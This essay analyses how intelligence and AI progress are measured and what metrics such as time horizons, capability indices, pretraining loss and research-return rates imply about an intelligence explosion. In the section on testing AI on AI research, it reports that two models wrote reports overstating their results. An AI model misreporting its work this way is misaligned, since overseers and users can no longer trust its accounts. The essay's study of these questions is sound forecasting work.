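Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though meant to approximate interval scales. An IQ of 140 isn't twice an IQ of 70, because the average of 100 is a convention. If psychologists had set it at 200 and kept the same spacing, those two people would score 240 and 170. Stevens thought that nobody needs to define zero intelligence, because people differ little compared with the amount they all have. Similarly, people can choose a coat without knowing about absolute zero. But comparing humans with mice, or with machines far beyond humans, covers a much wider range, so the position of zero matters.

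Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* describes a long argument among statisticians about these categories. Stevens himself admitted that psychologists often get useful results by averaging scores that are strictly only ordinal. The categories are therefore a poor guide to choosing statistical methods, but they are still a good warning about growth curves, because a conclusion that reverses when someone renumbers the scores can't be about the machines.

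### A thousand times human intelligence

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) describes an explosion that ends two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, or at 100H to 1,000H if human intelligence is 1H. Taken literally, these figures require a ratio scale. Yet the essay concedes that no existing measure of general intelligence is precise, objective and usable far beyond the human range. It treats "intelligence explosion" as a qualitative idea that needs only a common-sense understanding of intelligence.

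The essay explains the numbers as rates of discovery, so at 1,000H machines would produce new knowledge and inventions a thousand times as fast as humans do now. If the whole factor came from speed, a machine could go from school physics to relativity in a day, which at that speed is about 2.7 years of thought. Three days might be a fairer estimate, and just as astonishing, since Einstein took about nine years to get from school to special relativity.

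Discoveries per year have a true zero, so this version of the target makes sense. But it measures the pace of science, which a thousand extra human scientists would also speed up. A world could reach 1,000H without any mind smarter than a human. Someone would also have to decide how many ordinary inventions count as much as the theory of relativity.

Loosemore and Goertzel also say that machines could end up as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice or cockroaches. This comparison requires a way to tell whether two distances are equal, but not a scale with a zero point. They decline to say how far humans are beyond either animal. A reader can still picture an enormous difference, but can't work out from it whether machines are halfway to that level.

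### Absolute and relative growth

Even on a ratio scale, "accelerating" has two meanings, which Thorstad distinguishes. Absolute growth is the number of units gained, so going from 1 to 2 is the same amount of growth as going from 2 to 3. Relative growth is the percentage gained, so going from 1 to 2 is the same as going from 2 to 4. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, but its relative growth is constant.

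*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a common family of models in which capability A grows at a rate of kAʳ. The constant k sets the pace, and r determines how strongly current capability affects further growth.

| Value of r | Type of growth | Units gained per year | Percentage gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | Constant | Falls |
| 1 | Exponential | Rises | Constant |
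| More than 1 | Hyperbolic | Rises | Rises, and A becomes infinite on a definite date |

Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take about twenty. Most authors therefore mean hyperbolic growth when they describe an intelligence explosion.

In Bostrom's example with falling recalcitrance, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months on its way to infinity at 18. These figures, which Thorstad reports, fit the formula

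I = 1 / (2^(1 − t/18) − 1),

where t is the time in months and I starts at 1. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, the next 4.7, then 2.7 and then 1.5. Intelligence is only 16 times its starting level after about 16.4 months, and nearly all the growth comes in the last few weeks.

Each machine in this series could instead be scored by the number of months it took to arrive. The order stays the same because later machines are always better, but the curve becomes a straight line that rises one point a month and stops at 18. Scoring by arrival date straightens any curve that rises without a break. This scale is silly, but it is consistent with the order of the machines, so anyone who prefers Bostrom's curve has to explain what a unit of intelligence lets a machine do.

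Milder changes of scale have milder effects. Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also describes growth at a rate of A log A, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Starting from 2, such a quantity passes a million after three units of time, while ordinary exponential growth, at a rate of A, reaches only about 40. Taking its logarithm gives an ordinary exponential curve. But a curve that becomes infinite on a certain date still does so after taking logarithms, and removing the infinity requires a scale with an upper limit.

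*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a hyperbola could fit real growth well for a while and then fail as growth levelled off into an S-curve. Even a short period of good fit might cover a huge range of capability. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, so real growth must stop following it before then, but that is a weak reason to dismiss the growth it predicts up to that point.

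### A chess program that approaches perfection

Hutter uses chess to show how a change of scale can create an infinity. Perfect play exists in chess, so he gives it an intelligence of 1. He then imagines that, before time 1, the best program available at time t has an intelligence of t. On this scale, the program's intelligence rises steadily towards 1 without exploding.

Suppose someone measures the same program by 1/(1 − I) instead. This is a monotone transformation, so better programs still get higher scores.

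| Time | Original score, I | New score, 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

The new score exceeds any given limit before time 1. Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity that probably involves no real explosion of intelligence. He finds the original scale more plausible, because adding 0.001 to a score should make a program only a tiny bit more intelligent. A perfect program should be 1,000 times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, rather than infinitely more intelligent.

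Whether the original scale is more plausible depends on what the score counts. Suppose I is the share of games that a program finishes without a mistake. Then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of games it takes to make its first mistake. An increase in I from 0.99 to 0.999 means that the program makes a mistake in one game in 1,000 instead of one in 100. Someone who plays the program occasionally would never notice, but an airline choosing software to land its planes would care a great deal about a similar improvement. Both scores describe something real, and each has a true zero.

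Hutter's conclusion about chess still seems right. At time 1, the program goes from almost never making a mistake to never making one. A spectator would see nothing special when the curve reaches infinity.

### The ceiling on universal intelligence

Universal intelligence also has an upper limit. The total reward in each environment and the sum of the weights are both at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. The idealised agent AIXI gets the highest score, but no computer can run it, so real machines can only approach that score. Hutter says that "at face value" this would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

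This ceiling comes partly from the choice of units, since any score out of 1 has a maximum. But rescaling the scores wouldn't produce an agent better than AIXI, because a monotone transformation preserves the order of the agents. It can change the distance between AIXI and the other agents, and the case for or against an explosion depends on that distance.

Hutter therefore asks where humans are on the scale. If humans are far below the top, they might see machines race past them in what looks like an explosion, even though there is a limit. If humans are already close to the top, even machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but still comprehensible. He doubts that humans are near the top but can't rule it out. He notes that behaviour that seemed irrational often turns out sensible once observers identify the right goal.

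He also allows that in a society of agents that are all nearly as good as AIXI, a tiny advantage might determine which of them survives or holds power. He compares this to a race in which the winner takes everything after finishing a split second ahead. He admits that this analogy is weak. A better one is competition that compounds. If two traders start with equal funds and one ends every round 0.1% further ahead of the other, that trader is about 22,000 times richer after 10,000 rounds. An examiner who tested both on single trades could easily miss the difference.

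This possibility makes the ceiling much less reassuring. A limit on the score doesn't limit the consequences of a higher score, because those also depend on what the agents compete for and how often they compete. But a small difference in score matters little if the agents don't compete or if luck determines most of the results.

### Whether progress has been linear

Thorstad uses historical evidence to argue that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Proportional growth would have made computers 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. Anyone who accepts the figure should explain what kind of intelligence it measures and why more of it would proportionately increase the ability to design machines.

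The main evidence comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compares computing power with performance in five fields.

| Field | Change that went with ten times more computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 more rating points |
| Go | 246 more rating points |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Average error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit |
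| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 6.7 more points out of 100 |
| Drilling for oil (BP only) | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points, after allowing for wells getting harder to find |

The evidence varies in quality, and the protein result rests on only five systems. Still, each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of similar size, so results grew roughly linearly as computing power grew exponentially. Thorstad concludes that linear progress is the best one can expect from exponential growth in computing power. Thorstad invites advocates of an intelligence explosion to name a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, but says nobody has yet offered a plausible one.

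For chess and Go, the straight line depends on the rating system. Both use Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to win this share of the available points, with a draw counting as half a win:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player with a 400-point Elo lead is expected to score 10/11 of the available game points, or ten for every one the opponent scores. A lead of 800 raises these odds to 100 to 1, and a lead of 1,200 raises them to 1,000 to 1. Each additional 400 Elo points multiplies the odds by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in odds.

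Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019, which is a linear trend. Measured by odds, the same gains amount to playing strength growing by about 24% a year and doubling every 3.2 years, which is a consistent exponential trend of the kind Thorstad asked for.

An Elo rating has no true zero, because adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. It is therefore an interval scale, while playing strength measured by odds is a ratio scale. The program Stockfish had a rating of 3,547 in 2021, and the highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Stockfish's rating is 23% higher, but this percentage is meaningless because adding 1,000 points to both ratings would reduce it to 17%. A meaningful comparison is that Stockfish would win about 46 points for every one of Carlsen's, provided that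 ratings from computer and human tournaments are comparable.

Thompson and colleagues take logarithms of Elo ratings to estimate how output depends on computing power, and they get a very small exponent of 0.05 for chess. But the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, and a different choice would have produced a different exponent. For this reason, Stevens allowed logarithms only on ratio scales, which have a true zero.

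*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) shows how to calculate an exponent that doesn't depend on the rating scale's zero point. If ten times more computing power adds c points to a player's rating, strength grows as computing power raised to c/400. For the chess programs, the exponent is 242/400, or about 0.6, so ten times more computing power makes a program about four times as strong.

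Chess strength therefore does grow less than proportionally to computing power, as Thorstad says. But Thorstad also infers that, if intelligence grows this way, exponential growth in intelligence would need faster-than-exponential growth in computing power. That is true if intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power, but not if it grows as computing power raised to a fixed exponent. With an exponent of 0.6, each doubling of computing power multiplies strength by about 1.5, so exponential growth in computing power produces exponential growth in strength at a slower rate.

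The exponent also varies between games. Neumann and Gros trained versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, and found an exponent of 0.55 for both Connect Four and Pentago. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports that in Hex, a program trained with twice as much computing power as its opponent wins about two-thirds of the games. Those odds of 2 to 1 imply an exponent of 1. The odds would be the same in a lottery where one player draws two random numbers, the other draws one, and the highest number wins. Neumann and Gros calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from the ratings in the same Hex experiments, which would mean that strength grew faster than computing power.

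Both scales are valid. Elo is useful to developers because a straight line makes it easy to plan how much computing power a target rating requires, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes. Odds also don't grow forever. For example, the Connect Four ratings levelled off once the programs came close to perfect play.

The other three fields have ceilings that make long exponential growth impossible. A drilling success rate can't exceed 100%, and neither can the match between a predicted protein and a real one. The average error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, or by a third of a degree for every tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, a billion times more computing power would remove the error, which is hardly possible when tiny changes in today's weather can alter the forecast. If accuracy is measured as 1 divided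 by the error, it would become infinite at that point, as Hutter's chess program does. A forecaster could therefore draw the same record as a steady decline in error or as an accelerating rise in accuracy.

Thorstad's demand for an explanation still stands. At 37.6 points a year, chess programs became about 670,000 times stronger between 1957 and 2019, measured by their odds of winning, but nobody thinks this made them any better at designing chess programs. Exponential growth is easy to find on some scale, so an argument for an intelligence explosion needs growth on a scale that also predicts how well a machine can improve machines.

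A similar disagreement appears in the comments on *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post announcing a reply to Thorstad and other sceptics. One reader objects that AI systems need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy, so doubling the computing power shouldn't count as doubling the number of researchers. The author answers that copies of an AI researcher would work on many tasks at once rather than try to become more accurate at one. The reader then asks whether five copies of a chatbot would produce ideas five times as good. They probably wouldn't, but they could run five experiments in the time one copy takes to run one. Which comparison matters depends on whether progress is limited by the quality of ideas or the number of experiments.

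### What survives a change of scale

A monotone transformation can't change which system is better. If one model beats another at every task on a list, it still does after any such renumbering of the scores, and the first machine to surpass every human at a task is still the first. The dates don't change either, so AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 whichever scale of intelligence we use.

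Many predictions need only the order and dates of events. "Within two years of matching human AI researchers, machines will do all the work of designing their successors" refers to observable events. Loosemore and Goertzel note that society would have far more time to adapt if the first human-level machine took five years to double its intelligence than if it took two months. Although the time spans are clear, it isn't clear what doubling intelligence means. A government would learn more from a list of what the machine will be able to do by each date.

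Lists of milestones can bring the problem back, though. A list that contains only chess in 1997 and Go in 2016 has one gap of nineteen years. Adding the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which IBM's Watson won in 2011, splits it into gaps of fourteen and five years, and progress seems to speed up. Both lists are accurate, but counting each event as one equal step is a choice of scale.

This difficulty doesn't arise for effects that have their own units. Money has a true zero, so an economy that doubles after adjusting for inflation has doubled whether economists count in dollars or yen. Vinding's question of whether the world economy will ever double in less than a year therefore has an answer even if nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence.

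## What forecasters measure instead of intelligence

People who forecast AI progress usually measure quantities with clear units rather than intelligence itself, such as the hours a person would need for a task or the amount of computation a given result requires. Each of these captures only part of "faster or more successfully."

### Time horizons

The best-known of these quantities is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

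METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. If an agent succeeds at 90% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 10% of sixteen-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is two hours. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which on this curve is about 32 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was typically about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

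The time horizon measures only success, so two agents that succeed at the same tasks get the same horizon even if one is faster. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

A model with a two-hour horizon can be much more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore have helped it only on the last group.

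The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. A long task also has to be a single piece of work, such as debugging a complex system where every repair reveals a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve one each and finish in an hour.

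The people who set the human times have about five years' relevant experience on average, but they start each task with no background on it. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. An engineer who already knew the code would often need much less time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of that engineer's work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

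Models did less well where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They are improving at this kind of work, though. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

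### How reliable the hours are

METR averages only the successful human attempts at each task. If three people finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up after ten, the failure doesn't count. For some tasks nobody succeeded, so METR estimated the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for these problems. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon might be 4 hours or 23.

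The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. The growth rate is therefore much better established than the length of the horizons in hours, unless the error is larger for long tasks than for short ones. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out, because METR might have given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

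Estimated time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

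Tasks that take humans longer aren't always much harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models moved through the easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour. Some of the rapid growth in that period came from how little the tasks differed in difficulty. The growth since then is harder to explain this way, because beyond half an hour, longer tasks are harder for AI.

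Estimates for the best models are also very uncertain. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, although METR got it from different tasks.

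Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the hours also mislead people about ordinary work. He reports that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. This is strong evidence against reading a horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to a machine. METR itself says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that models do worse on messy ones. The comparison is weaker evidence against the trend, because horizons on messy work could be much shorter and still double every few months. Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, but four months is a short period.

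### Epoch AI's capability index

METR needs to know how long people take, while Epoch AI's capability index uses only the scores that models get on benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, supplies the method. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and chooses the numbers so that this formula fits the known results as closely as possible:

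predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

The number *a* controls how sharply scores rise on a benchmark. If *a* is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a model one point better 73%, and a model three points better 95%. Above that level, models' scores barely differ, so harder benchmarks are needed. The formula links old and new benchmarks through the models that took both. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model can therefore get a capability score without taking every test.

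The index measures only success, so a model that takes a week to answer gets the same score as one that takes a second, unless the benchmark has a time limit. Like an Elo rating, the index has no true zero, so "10% more capable" has no meaning on it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, also doubts that one point represents the same improvement everywhere on such a scale.

Time horizons grow exponentially, while scores on the index seem to grow more linearly, but both can describe the same progress. Suppose three successive models score 140, 150 and 160 and have time horizons of one, five and twenty-five hours. The index rises by ten points each time, while the horizon rises first by four hours and then by twenty. If each ten-point gain always goes with a fivefold longer horizon, either set of figures can be calculated from the other. The forecasters Naam criticises make this kind of conversion.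 A steep rise in hours is therefore not evidence of an explosion when the same models' scores rise steadily.

A change of pace that appears on both scales is better evidence. Progress has sped up by either standard if horizons are doubling in less time and the index is gaining more points a year. Horizons now double in less than four months, down from seven, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic's models have gained index points about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

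The acceleration may not extend to all abilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools. Computers can check work in programming and mathematics, so developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

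### Pretraining loss

AI companies also measure language models without giving them tasks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Companies often express the loss as perplexity. A model has a perplexity of 1 if it always assigns all its probability to the correct continuation, and 2 if it always splits its probability equally between two continuations, one of which is correct.

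In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed collection of its own code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

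Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code by earning rewards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives Kaplan's figures for some OpenAI models. The last column uses Anthropic's own version of the capability index, whose scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

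| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best, but o1 and o3 do better on the benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same text-prediction loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. The two measures rank the models differently, so changing the units can't reconcile them. The index is the better measure for someone who cares about achieving goals, because predicting text is only a means to most of what people want from a model.

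Kaplan has two other objections to using loss as a limit. A company could change its measured loss by adjusting the mix of training data or the format of the test. A limit on loss might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Another reason loss is a poor indicator of an explosion is that its fall must eventually slow, even if machines keep getting better at designing their successors. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year from GPT-4.5's level, it would reach zero in less than six years, and a model would then predict every word of unfamiliar code with certainty. That is impossible, because programmers make some choices that nobody could foresee.

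### Returns to software research

None of these measures shows whether better AI leads to faster improvement in AI. Forecasters who study that question often use software efficiency, which compares how much computing developers need to reach the same level of performance. If a new training method reaches last year's level with half the computing, software efficiency has doubled.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that software efficiency grows about sixfold a year, doubling roughly every four and a half months. Kaplan writes that this kind of progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, less than outsiders had usually estimated.

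Software could drive an intelligence explosion without any new chips, because once AI systems do all the research, doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Whether this happens depends on what Forethought calls r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles.

Suppose the first doubling of research input takes a year. The second requires twice as much new work, because the total to be doubled is now twice as large. But software efficiency has risen by a factor of 2^r, so the AI researchers work 2^r times as fast. The second doubling therefore takes 2 / 2^r years, and each later doubling takes 2 / 2^r times as long as the one before.

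| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings of input | Time for 10 doublings | Gain in software efficiency after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 87% | 3.9 years | 5.8 years | about 4,100 times |
| 1 | 100% | 5 years | 10 years | about 1,000 times |
| 0.8 | 115% | 6.7 years | 20 years | about 260 times |

When r is above 1, the doublings keep getting shorter. With r at 1.2, infinitely many of them would fit into 7.7 years, although real software would reach some limit first. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, efficiency still rises without a ceiling but takes longer and longer to double. (This r is not the exponent in the growth formula kAʳ given earlier, although 1 is the dividing line for both.)

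The model resembles Chalmers's proportionality thesis but uses quantities that people can try to count. If efficiency doubled six times while research input doubled five times, r was 1.2 over that period. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) puts r between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI takes over the research, with a central estimate of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling would take about one and a half times as long as the last, and at 3.6, about a sixth as long. The central estimate favours an explosion, but the low end of the range clearly would not produce one.

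The main objection is that researchers need both ideas and chips to run experiments. Past researchers had more computing every year, whereas the model assumes a fixed amount. Suppose that doubling both the researchers and the computing doubles the research done, but doubling the researchers alone raises it by only about 41% (a factor of the square root of 2). With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 32% longer than the last, and there is no explosion. In a stricter version of the objection, experiments set an absolute limit, so beyond some point extra researchers don't speed up the research.

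More efficient software also reduces the compute many experiments need, and better researchers can choose more informative ones, so the bottleneck may be less severe than this. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a recent doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic, apparently driven largely by AI labour, rules out the strongest forms of the objection. But Davidson thinks the bottleneck always came later in the most plausible forms, and calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

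### What counts as software progress

Estimates of r also depend on how people measure software efficiency. Some inventions help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which one method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A company that moved from small runs to large ones could count the whole fourfold gain as software progress, even though it would have gained only 10% with the same hardware.

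An r calculated from the company's records would therefore be too high for predicting what AI could do with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson expects the error to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their training runs doesn't change much in that time. This is a guess, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle it.

The estimate of r also depends on whether better training data counts as better software. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. The combined gain is about 44-fold, or 5.5 doublings, of which better models account for 1.9. If research input had doubled four times over those years, r would be about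 1.4 with data included, which is high enough to imply an explosion, and about 0.5 without it, which is too low.

A fairer calculation would leave out both the work that went into data and the gains from it, which would bring the figures closer together. The right choice depends on what AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could do themselves. They could filter existing text or write new exercises, but they couldn't pay thousands of doctors to write out their reasoning unless someone gave them the money.

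### Testing AI on AI research

The calculation with r begins when AI can do the research, so it matters how close AI is to that point. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a direct test. Two models spent thousands of dollars on experiments, trying to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results.

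Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method. Reproducing a known idea is easier than coming up with it, so their results are weaker evidence of invention. This kind of test also soon stops being useful, because it works only until models are exposed to the discovery.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the outcome fits METR's finding that models are stronger at tasks with checkable answers than at those requiring judgement.

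AI helps more when a person is in charge and progress is easy to measure. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This study measures "faster" in the ordinary sense, as the time needed to reach an equally good result.

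Fable 5 thus helped considerably with speeding up a program but was nearly useless at inventing a new training method, although both are AI research. A company that used it to speed up programs would make faster progress but would still depend on people for new methods. METR (2026) judged a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

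### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

METR also estimated how much AI research had sped up inside one company. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before, and it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The "twice as fast" estimate also relies on the capability index, so it assumes that a point gained in 2026 is worth as much as a point gained in 2024.

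Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. This definition is based on results, but it covers only one job and is set against a specific group of humans.

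A speed-up of 1.7 becomes an explosion only if the progress it produces keeps increasing it. If it stayed constant, every ten years' worth of progress would take about six years. Davidson divides this loop into stages. A higher score on the capability index has to provide more research labour, which has to increase the total research effort, which has to raise the index further. The recent evidence made Davidson much more confident about the first stage, but only slightly more so about the second, where a shortage of chips could stop the loop.

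Time horizons and index scores can rise without any such loop. A company that doubled its human staff and bought more chips every year could raise both while AI did none of the research. The share of research that AI performs, one of the metrics in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is more relevant, but it too could reach 100% without an explosion. If r were 0.8, each doubling would take longer than the last even at a company where AI did all the research. The most relevant evidence would be a series of models that each sped up research more than the one before, on the same number of chips.

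If an explosion began, time horizons would be hard to keep up to date. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it needed new tasks by November. If horizons grew tenfold per year, a 27-hour horizon in November would reach 270 hours a year later, or nearly seven working weeks. To measure that in the usual way, METR would have to pay skilled people to spend that long on each task, and the models would improve while they worked.
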